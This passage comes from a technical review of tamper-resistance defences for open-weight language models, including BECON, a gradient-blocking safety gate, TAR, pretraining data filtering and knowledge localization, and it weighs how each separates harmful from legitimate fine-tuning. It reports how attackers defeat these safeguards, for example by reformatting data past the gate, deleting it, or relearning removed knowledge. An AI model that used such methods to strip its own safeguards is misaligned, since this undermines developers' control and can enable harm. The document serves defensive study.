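BECON's objective contains no term for benign tasks. In the linear experiments of Zheng and colleagues, penalising only the harmful task slowed the benign one almost as much, so there was reason to expect BECON to do the same. After fine-tuning, accuracy with BECON was higher on AGNews (88.5%, against 84.1% without it) but lower on GSM8K (16.0%, against 18.2%). BECON also lowered accuracy on ARC, a set of science questions, from 76.3% to 71.7% before any fine-tuning.

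The GSM8K result counts as a loss or a gain depending on the baseline. BECON reached 16.0% in both the hosted and open-weight tests. In the hosted experiments, a model that had received only ordinary refusal training reached 12.2% after fine-tuning on clean maths data, so BECON appeared to improve trainability. The open-weight test compared BECON with a model that had received neither refusal training nor BECON, and there BECON appeared to reduce trainability. The second comparison matters to a downloader who can choose an undefended model.

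BECON protected against some harmful data that the defender had not used. In another hosted test, Nguyen and colleagues replaced the BeaverTails attack data with 100 harmful examples from Qi and colleagues. After maths training, the harmful score was 2.5 with BECON and 11.3 with ordinary refusal training. Nguyen and colleagues still expect weaker protection when the harmful behaviour differs substantially from the defender's samples.

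The same approach can slow relearning. Nguyen and colleagues used an unlearning method to suppress a model's knowledge of hazardous biology, then trained it on some of the removed material. After three epochs, its accuracy on WMDP biology questions rose from 26% to 51%. With BECON's terms added to the unlearning, accuracy stayed at 26%. Training on 60 examples raised accuracy to 63% without those terms and 36% with them. The researchers used general text from Wikipedia to preserve other knowledge. They did not test whether the protected model could still learn harmless biology, which would be the most informative test of selectivity.

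### The Unidirectional Safety Gate: blocking known harmful activations

The Unidirectional Safety Gate is the fixed layer that Huang and colleagues add near the end of the network, together with a second part that reverses its effect on the model's answers. The defender constructs the layer's matrix $W$ from the hidden states of known harmful examples. All the directions perpendicular to those hidden states form their null space. If the columns of $V$ are perpendicular unit vectors that span it, the defender sets

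$$W=VV^{\mathsf T},$$

and $hW$ is then zero for every hidden state $h$ in the harmful set.

Suppose each hidden state has three numbers and the known harmful examples use only the first two, so $W$ is $\mathrm{diag}(0,0,1)$. A new harmful example with the hidden state $(2,1,0.1)$ would have a ratio $\|hW\|/\|h\|$ of about 0.04, while a benign example with the hidden state $(2,1,2)$ would have a ratio of 0.67. A threshold of 0.1 would block the first and pass the second. The gate treats an example as safe if its hidden state has a large enough component in directions that the known harmful examples hardly use.

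Huang and colleagues attribute the blocking to the layer's formula, which makes gradients vanish when $hW$ is near zero. But the part that reverses the layer cancels this effect. For the hidden state $(2,1,0.1)$, the layer multiplies the vector by 0.01 and the reversing part multiplies it by 100. Together they return the original vector and, by the chain rule, pass its gradient back unchanged. The blocking must therefore come from an explicit rule in the implementation, which sets the gradient to zero whenever the ratio falls below the threshold. In practice, the gate uses a detector of harmful activations to decide when to block gradients, so it can be only as selective as that detector.

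Harmful training raised Llama-3.1-8B's attack success rate on one dataset, JailbreakBench, from 1% to 74% without the gate, but left it at 1% with the gate. This result was close to guaranteed because the attacker's training examples were among those the defender had used to set the threshold, so the gate blocked all of them. The attacker also trained only the last five Transformer blocks, which all lie below the gate, so those weights received no gradient from the harmful data and could hardly change.

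The share of safe examples that got through is more informative. With thresholds strict enough to block every harmful reference example, it was 100% for both models in the tests built on JailbreakBench and on another set of blatantly harmful requests. On BeaverTails, it fell to 79% for Qwen3-14B and 69% for Llama-3.1-8B. A user fine-tuning the Llama model on 1,000 safe examples like those in BeaverTails would lose about 310 of them from training. These would probably not be a random sample, since the gate blocks the examples whose activations most resemble harmful ones. Someone whose examples all concern one sensitive subject could lose far more than 31%.

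The method can also cover only a limited number of harmful examples. Each new one tends to use some directions that the earlier ones did not, and after 13 to 91 examples, depending on the model and dataset, no perpendicular direction remained. Huang and colleagues therefore use the directions in which harmful hidden states are smallest, without requiring them to be exactly zero. A defender who covers more kinds of harm still blocks more legitimate training. With Qwen3-14B on BeaverTails, and a threshold that blocked 95% of harmful examples, all safe examples passed when the defender used 200 harmful ones, but just over 60% passed when the defender used 500.

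All of this assumes that users cannot delete the gate. To make that harder, Huang and colleagues suggest training a single block to imitate both the second part and the Transformer block that follows it, so that there is no separate piece to delete. They describe this as a preliminary check. It would also require moving the gate, because their main experiments put it after the last Transformer block.

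### Separation at the released weights

SEAM, BECON and the gate separate particular harmful data from benign data at one point in weight space. Further training moves the weights away from that point. If the weights change by $\Delta$, the harmful gradient becomes approximately

$$g_H(\theta+\Delta)\approx g_H(\theta)+H_H\Delta,$$

so a defender who controls only $g_H(\theta)$ has not controlled what follows.

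A model with one weight, $\theta$, shows how opposed gradients can become aligned. Let the benign loss be $\tfrac12(\theta-2)^2$ and the harmful loss be $\theta-\theta^2$ near the starting point. At $\theta=0$, the benign gradient is −2 and the harmful gradient is 1, so a harmful step raises the benign loss. After benign training moves the weight to $\theta=1$, both gradients are −1. A small step on either loss now lowers both, so the remaining benign training makes the model more harmful.

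The main experiments on SEAM and BECON start both harmful and benign training from the released weights, so they don't show whether protection survives a long benign run. Huang and colleagues tested this for the gate. They kept the gate and its threshold fixed while training Qwen3-14B on benign data unlike the data used for calibration. With a learning rate of $10^{-5}$, the gate still blocked all harmful examples and passed 78% of safe ones, almost the same as before. At $4\times10^{-5}$, it passed only 59% of safe examples. At $3\times10^{-4}$, it passed every example, harmful or safe. Training had changed the layers below the gate, so the same texts produced different activations.

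In a separate experiment, the gate continued to distinguish safe from harmful examples during four epochs of training on Alpaca, but the researchers readjusted the threshold at each checkpoint, which a developer cannot do after releasing the weights. The two experiments suggest that the activations can still contain the information needed to distinguish safe from harmful examples even when a fixed threshold no longer separates them correctly.

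### Independent stress tests

Developers of a defence usually choose both the attack used to test it and the attack's settings. *TamperBench* instead searches for settings that work well against each model, trying 40 for each type of attack. It covers 21 open-weight models, including five with added defences, and nine kinds of tampering. An attack counts only if the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a demanding test of knowledge and reasoning, falls by no more than 10% of its original value. This limit matters especially for self-destructive defences, which are meant to make harmful training damage the model's general ability.

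Every model failed, as the most successful attack on each reached a harmfulness score above 0.74 on a scale from 0 to 1 while staying within the limit. The benchmark also applied seven release-time defences to three models with about 8 billion parameters, and most made little difference to average harmfulness after malicious training. TAR lowered the highest harmfulness score on one model by 0.12, but the defended model scored only about 0.18 on MMLU-Pro before any attack, compared with 0.45 for the undefended version.

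*TamperBench* did not include SEAM, BECON or the Unidirectional Safety Gate, so its results don't refute them. It did include Booster, whose central term is very similar to BECON's plateau term, and SDD, another defence meant to make harmful training degrade the model. Both left average harmfulness within 0.04 of the undefended level on two of the three models. The benchmark tested only refusal-based defences, mostly on small models.

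Booster did better against weak harmful training, which the researchers limited to 64 steps, with harmful examples making up 2% of the data. When they tuned the defence for those conditions, harmfulness after training fell from 0.56 to 0.07 on Qwen3-8B. Against full-strength harmful training, harmfulness still reached at least 0.82 on every model tested with the tuned versions of Booster and TAR. A developer might therefore use such a defence to protect customers whose data contain a few harmful examples by accident, but not to stop someone who has collected harmful data on purpose.

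## Domain, data and user as dividing lines

A defence that treats harmful and benign training differently has to respond to some difference between them. That could be the subject of the data, a gap in the model's knowledge, how closely the data resemble the defender's own examples, or who the user is. Four cases help test these possibilities. An economist fine-tunes a model on economics texts. A vaccine laboratory trains on virology papers, some of which would interest a weapon-maker. A security firm trains on code that breaks into computers, to find weaknesses before criminals do. Two people with opposite aims have the same training file.

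### Training against simulated attacks

TAR, a method from 2024, distinguishes harmful from benign fine-tuning by the subject of the text. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* describes its two stages. The developer first suppresses hazardous knowledge by pushing the model's activations on hazardous text towards random vectors. The developer then simulates an attack by fine-tuning the model on hazardous text for 64 steps, measures how well the safeguard survived, and uses the result to adjust the weights from before the attack. The main experiments repeated this second stage's procedure 750 times. A further term in the objective preserves the model's predictions and activations on harmless text.

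If a simulated attack moves the weights from $\theta$ to $\theta+\Delta$, the exact adjustment depends on how $\Delta$ would change with $\theta$, which means tracing all 64 steps backwards. TAR treats $\Delta$ as fixed instead. It computes the gradient at $\theta+\Delta$ and applies it at $\theta$. Even this shortcut contains information about curvature. Suppose the attacker takes a single step, $\Delta=-\eta g_H$, and the developer wants the harmful loss to be high afterwards. The developer then moves the weights along

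$$\nabla\mathcal{L}_H(\theta+\Delta)\approx g_H-\eta H_Hg_H.$$

The first term raises the harmful loss. The second term shrinks the harmful gradient, because $H_Hg_H$ is the gradient of $\tfrac12\|g_H\|^2$. Simulating the attack therefore pushes the model towards the kind of plateau that BECON targets directly.

In practice, maximising the harmful loss worked badly. The loss spiked during the attacker's first few steps, then fell and stayed low. TAR worked better when it maximised entropy, which measures how evenly the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. The model's predictions on hazardous text were then still uncertain at the end of the simulated attack.

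They then ran 26 attacks, most of them 500 steps long. Average accuracy on hazardous biology questions after the attacks was 35.2% with TAR, 64.9% with the unlearning method RMU and 70.5% with no defence. But TAR lowered general knowledge accuracy from 67.3% to 54.7% even before any attack, so every user gets a less capable model. Cutting the weight of the tamper-resistance term to a quarter kept general knowledge accuracy at 62.5% but raised hazardous biology accuracy after the attacks to 39.9%.

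In the retest by Rosati and colleagues, this resistance held only at the lowest learning rate. They trained on WMDP questions, whereas TAR's developers had trained on biology texts, which may explain part of the difference in results.

### Why economics is the easy case

TAR's economics test gives limited evidence that a defense can separate one subject from another. The model defended against hazardous biology gained five points on economics and only two on the hazardous questions. A second model, defended against hazardous chemistry, improved from 58.6% to 62.8% on economics and became slightly worse at the chemistry. Both runs used a learning rate of $2\times10^{-6}$, at most a tenth of the rate in most of the attacks, so they don't show whether training on economics would work at a more usual rate.

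Economics texts contain no facts about pathogens, so learning from them cannot directly restore what the defence suppressed. Their activations also differ considerably from those of biology texts. Since the gradient inner product at a layer contains the inner product of the activations, this difference tends to keep the two kinds of training from affecting each other. The vaccine laboratory's data has neither advantage, because a paper on how a virus enters human cells shares vocabulary, activations and many facts with hazardous material.

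TAR's developers did not test whether a defended model can learn nearby biology, and they trained the model to resist some ordinary biology. To build a stand-in for dangerous data, they had a language model sort biology texts from a public corpus into "cellular biology" and everything else, then used the cell biology as attack data. A cell biologist who fine-tuned the model would therefore be using the kind of data it was trained to resist. The developers used the remaining biology texts to preserve knowledge. They also fine-tuned on those texts to check whether this would restore hazardous knowledge, but did not report whether the model learned the texts themselves.

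The study warns benign users to keep hazardous text out of their data. When TAR withstands an attack, the model's general accuracy afterward is low too, so a contaminated dataset could ruin a legitimate model. An economist can easily follow this advice, but the vaccine laboratory may not be able to, because it wants the model to learn the hazardous text.

Security code has the same problem. TAR's hazardous data for cybersecurity were about 18,000 write-ups from capture-the-flag contests, in which participants explain how they broke into deliberately vulnerable systems. Students and professional defenders learn from these write-ups. After the attacks, the defended model averaged 28.6% accuracy on hazardous cybersecurity questions, compared with 46.4% for the undefended model. A security firm that trained the defended model on the same write-ups with the same settings would meet the same resistance.

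### Leaving knowledge out of the model

A developer can also draw the line before release, by controlling what the model learns, and leave later training alone. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch after filtering their data for knowledge related to biological weapons. A keyword list flagged documents that contained at least two suspicious terms. The stronger filter removed every flagged document, which was 8.42% of the documents in the main stage of training. In a weaker version, a classifier reviewed the documents flagged in the final stage of training and restored some of them.

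The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 305 million tokens of hazard-related scientific text, more than ten times what earlier defences had withstood. Fine-tuning them on harmless Wikipedia text restored none of the missing knowledge. The same training quickly undid circuit breaking, which suppresses knowledge in an already trained model by scrambling its activations on hazardous text.

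The argument against selective defences does not apply to filtering, because filtering does not impede any direction in weight space. A filtered model is an ordinary model that was not trained on certain documents, and gradient descent works on it as usual. The attacker needs more steps only because the model has more to learn. The economist's fine-tuning needs no extra steps, but the vaccine laboratory has to teach the model the missing virology, which takes as much training as it would take an attacker with the same data.

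Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, put the cost of using that training to undo O'Brien and colleagues' filter at under $100 for anyone who has suitable data. Getting the data may be the greater obstacle, since the WMDP datasets and questions cost over $200,000 to make. The need for data favours people with expertise. A vaccine laboratory probably has good data already, but a trained biologist with bad intentions might too.

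Even without fine-tuning, the filtered models answered hazardous questions well when the prompt included a passage containing the answer. Filtering can keep out precise facts, but it does not seem to work for attitudes. Models whose developers had filtered out toxic text did not consistently resist harmful fine-tuning better than unfiltered ones.

### Steering knowledge into removable parameters

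Data filtering depends on accurate labels. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, point out that the filter in *Deep Ignorance* catches 98% of the hazardous documents but has a precision of 44%, so more than half of the documents it flags are not hazardous. They instead use knowledge localization, which is meant to tolerate labelling errors better.

*Gradient Routing* (2024), which introduced the idea, confined what a 0.7-billion-parameter model learned from 20 virology-related tokens to a small group of neurons, then deleted those neurons. Even after retraining on virology, the loss on hazardous biology text remained 0.182 higher than before the deletion, compared with 0.032 for general text.

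In Shilov and colleagues' version, the developer reserves a few neurons and attention heads in every layer for the unwanted subject. For examples labelled as that subject, training discards the gradients for all but the reserved parameters. For examples labelled harmless, training temporarily sets the reserved parameters to zero, so the rest of the network learns to work without them. Unlabelled examples update all parameters as usual. After training, the developer permanently sets the reserved parameters to zero.

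A model with two weights shows how reserving one for labelled examples can also contain the effect of examples that the labels missed. Let the output be $r+f$, where $f$ is the reserved weight, and suppose the unwanted fact requires an output of 1. Ordinary training from zero raises both weights to 0.5, so deleting $f$ leaves half the fact behind. If labelled examples have already raised $f$ to 0.9 while $r$ is still 0, the error left for unlabelled examples to correct is only 0.1. Training on them raises each weight by 0.05, so deleting $f$ removes almost all of the fact, leaving only $r = 0.05$.

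Shilov and colleagues measured this leakage in small models trained on English and Spanish stories, with Spanish as the unwanted subject. When a fifth of the Spanish text was unlabelled, the network left after the deletion had learned about as much from 144 million unlabelled tokens as an ordinary model would learn from 965,000, less than 1% as many.

They also looked at the gradients with all masking turned off. Relative to the size of the weights, Spanish text mainly changed the reserved weights, and English text mainly changed the others. This is about the clearest evidence that a developer can train a network in which two kinds of data send much of their gradient to different weights. The separation was only partial, because the unreserved weights received updates of similar size from both languages. Spanish is also much easier to distinguish from English than dangerous virology is from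 useful virology.

A more realistic test removed knowledge of biology from a model with 254 million parameters trained on Wikipedia. The table shows how much biology text each model needed in retraining to match one that had learned biology normally.

| Method | Biology tokens to relearn |
|---|---|
| RMU, applied after training | 13 million |
| Filter that removes biology articles | 85 million |
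| Filter that also removes medicine, chemistry and environment | 92 million |
| Knowledge localization | 92 million |

Localization matched the stricter filter and did less damage to knowledge of medicine, chemistry and environmental science than that filter did, though more than the filter that removed only biology. It also made training on general knowledge 5% to 6% less efficient. The models were small, and biology is a far broader target than anyone would want to remove from a real product.

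### What neighbouring subjects lose

The vaccine laboratory needs to know how much legitimate biology is lost along with the hazardous part. O'Brien and colleagues describe the effect of filtering as minor for the general abilities they wanted to preserve, which included high-school and college biology. However, they left virology and medical genomics, the subjects the laboratory cares about, out of this measure because they overlap too much with the hazardous questions.

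*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) uses medicine as a stand-in for a dangerous subject and biology as the closest subject to preserve. Its method filters out medical documents and, while the model is being built, takes one step of gradient ascent on medical text after every 50 ordinary training steps to make the model worse at medicine. The table shows results for models with about a billion parameters. The losses measure how improbable the correct answers to test questions are under a model, relative to a model trained on everything.

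| Method | Rise in biology loss | Rise in medicine loss | Medical tokens to relearn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering documents | 0.44 | 1.27 | 0.10 million |
| Filtering individual tokens | 1.01 | 3.04 | 0.23 million |
| Filtering documents, then RMU | 1.13 | 4.69 | 0.15 million |
| DETER | 0.59 | 4.09 | 2.09 million |

Every method hurt biology, including plain filtering. DETER was the most selective. Its biology loss rose about a seventh as much as its medicine loss, compared with about a third for plain filtering. DETER also multiplied the number of tokens needed to relearn medicine by 20, but the resulting 2.09 million tokens is still only 0.01% of the tokens used in pretraining. A doctor who wanted to restore the model's medical knowledge would need the extra tokens too.

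Filtering withstood 0.10 million tokens of fine-tuning in this experiment, 85 million in the Wikipedia experiment and over 300 million in *Deep Ignorance*, so numbers from different studies are not comparable. Glarou and Jaggi gave their attacker the fastest learning rate they could find, and the attacker only had to match the unfiltered model's loss on medical papers. Some of the drop in loss probably came from learning the style of such papers.

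These biology losses describe the models before fine-tuning, so they show the performance a biologist would start from but not how quickly the model would then learn. None of these studies compares how fast defended and undefended language models learn a legitimate subject closely related to the forbidden one.

Some evidence suggests the opposite risk, that training on a neighbouring subject can restore ability on the forbidden one. Maiwald and colleagues removed viral proteins and their close relatives from the training data of protein language models, which learn to predict missing amino acids in protein sequences. Performance on other proteins hardly changed. They then fine-tuned the largest filtered model to predict the effects of mutations, using only non-viral proteins. Its average correlation with laboratory results on viral proteins rose from 0.141 to 0.214, which closed 63% of the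 gap to the original unfiltered model. On a separate set of viral tests, the same training closed 33% of the gap.

So a biologist who never uses viral data can restore part of an ability that the filter was meant to remove, though the unfiltered model gained more from the same training. Someone who used viral sequences could recover the rest for less than $80 of computing, and most of those sequences are public.

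A small rise in a hazard score after training on legitimate biology might not mean that dangerous knowledge has returned. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues tried to strengthen their filter by adding false documents about biological threats, but training on these documents often raised the filtered models' scores on hazardous questions. One version of the documents was full of high-school cell biology. The false statements can hardly have taught the models the right answers, and the researchers suspect that the biological vocabulary helped them guess better on multiple-choice tests.

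### Distance from the defender's examples

Subjects have no sharp borders, so in practice a defence responds to how closely new data resemble the samples its developer used. TAR's results depended heavily on those samples. One kind of attack trained on harmless and hazardous text in separate stages. When TAR's developers left such attacks out of their simulations, the attacks raised the model's accuracy on hazardous biology to 58.7%. When the developers included them, accuracy reached only 29.7%. Average accuracy across all 26 attacks also fell, from 44.9% to 35.2%, so the benefit extended somewhat beyond the kind of attack they had added.

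Defences that rely on activations have a similar weakness. SEAM was less effective against categories of harm it had not seen, and BECON's developers expect the same of BECON. Huang and colleagues warn that changing the format of the data can get harmful examples past their gate. Each example that gets through also changes the layers below the gate, which can gradually bring other harmful examples past the threshold.

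Similarity to hazardous data is also a poor guide to a user's purpose. The vaccine laboratory's papers may closely resemble the defender's hazardous samples, while an attack written in an unusual format may not. A defence based on distance from those samples could therefore block the laboratory and miss the attack. Tightening the threshold blocks more legitimate fine-tuning as well as more attacks, as the gate's results on BeaverTails showed.

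The text surrounding security code sometimes helps to tell harmful updates from benign ones. In the emergent misalignment experiments, training on insecure code did not make models broadly malicious when the user's message said the code was for teaching. A defence could perhaps use that message, but an attacker who knows this can add the same sentence to every example, and the model will still learn to write insecure code.

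When Maiwald and colleagues filtered only some families of viruses out of the training data, the model's performance fell mostly on those families, so it remained useful to researchers who study other viruses. But a developer who filters this way has to list in advance every family that might be dangerous.

### Authorization

Two people who fine-tune on the same file produce the same updates. A developer who wants to help one and hinder the other therefore needs information from outside the training run, such as proof of identity or of membership in an approved institution. Someone then has to check that proof at a point the user can't bypass.

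Hosted training is the simplest arrangement, because the provider keeps the weights and can refuse a job. The provider could also control access to knowledge separately from the model. O'Brien and colleagues suggest pairing a filtered model with a database of dual-use information that only trusted users can search. This uses a weakness they found in filtered models, which can still use facts supplied in the prompt.

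Developers could also make two models. With knowledge localization, a single training run produces a full version and, once the developer deletes the reserved parameters, a restricted one. Shilov and colleagues propose giving the full version to trusted users in fields such as medical research and biosecurity. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) similarly proposes that companies that keep their weights private offer a filtered model to the public and a fully capable one to approved users. The developer could make the capable model by training the filtered one on the missing content. According to the paper, this should be reasonably efficient for the developer but still expensive for an attacker.

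The two-model arrangement gives up less openness than hosting everything. Anyone could download and train the restricted version, and only access to the removed knowledge would need permission. But approved users who receive the full weights can copy them, and one leak would permanently end the arrangement. Keeping the full version on the provider's servers avoids this.

A protected component could in principle enforce permissions on a downloaded model. Huang and colleagues suggest protecting their gate by freezing it, encrypting it or merging it with neighbouring computation. The gate does not check who the user is, so authorization would also need, for example, a key that unlocks the blocked gradients. The model could not be fully open, because a user who can edit every weight and every line of code can remove such a check.

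Authorization also doesn't verify intent. A university address shows only where someone works, and a poisoner employed by a vaccine laboratory would pass the check while an honest amateur might not. Checking identity can still discourage abuse by making users traceable, and authorization is the only one of these dividing lines that can treat identical files differently depending on who submits them.

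### The four cases compared

The judgements about security code and authorization in this table are mostly inferences, because the experiments did not test them directly.

| Case | Subject of the data | Knowledge left out or removed | Distance from the defender's samples | Authorization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economics texts | Works in TAR's test, at a low learning rate | Works, with little cost to unrelated knowledge | Usually works, because the data are far from harmful samples | Unnecessary |
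| Legitimate biology near a dangerous topic | Fails if the defence covers the whole field, as TAR's did | Works partly; nearby knowledge suffers and users must teach what is missing | Unreliable; may block the laboratory and miss an unusual attack | Works if the provider can verify the laboratory |
| Security code for defence or attack | Fails, because both uses belong to the same subject | Fails; defenders lose the same knowledge as attackers | Works only if the two sides' data differ, and attackers can imitate defenders | Works if the provider can verify the firm |
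| One dataset, two people | Impossible | Impossible | Impossible | Possible, but only with hosting, restricted weights or a protected component |
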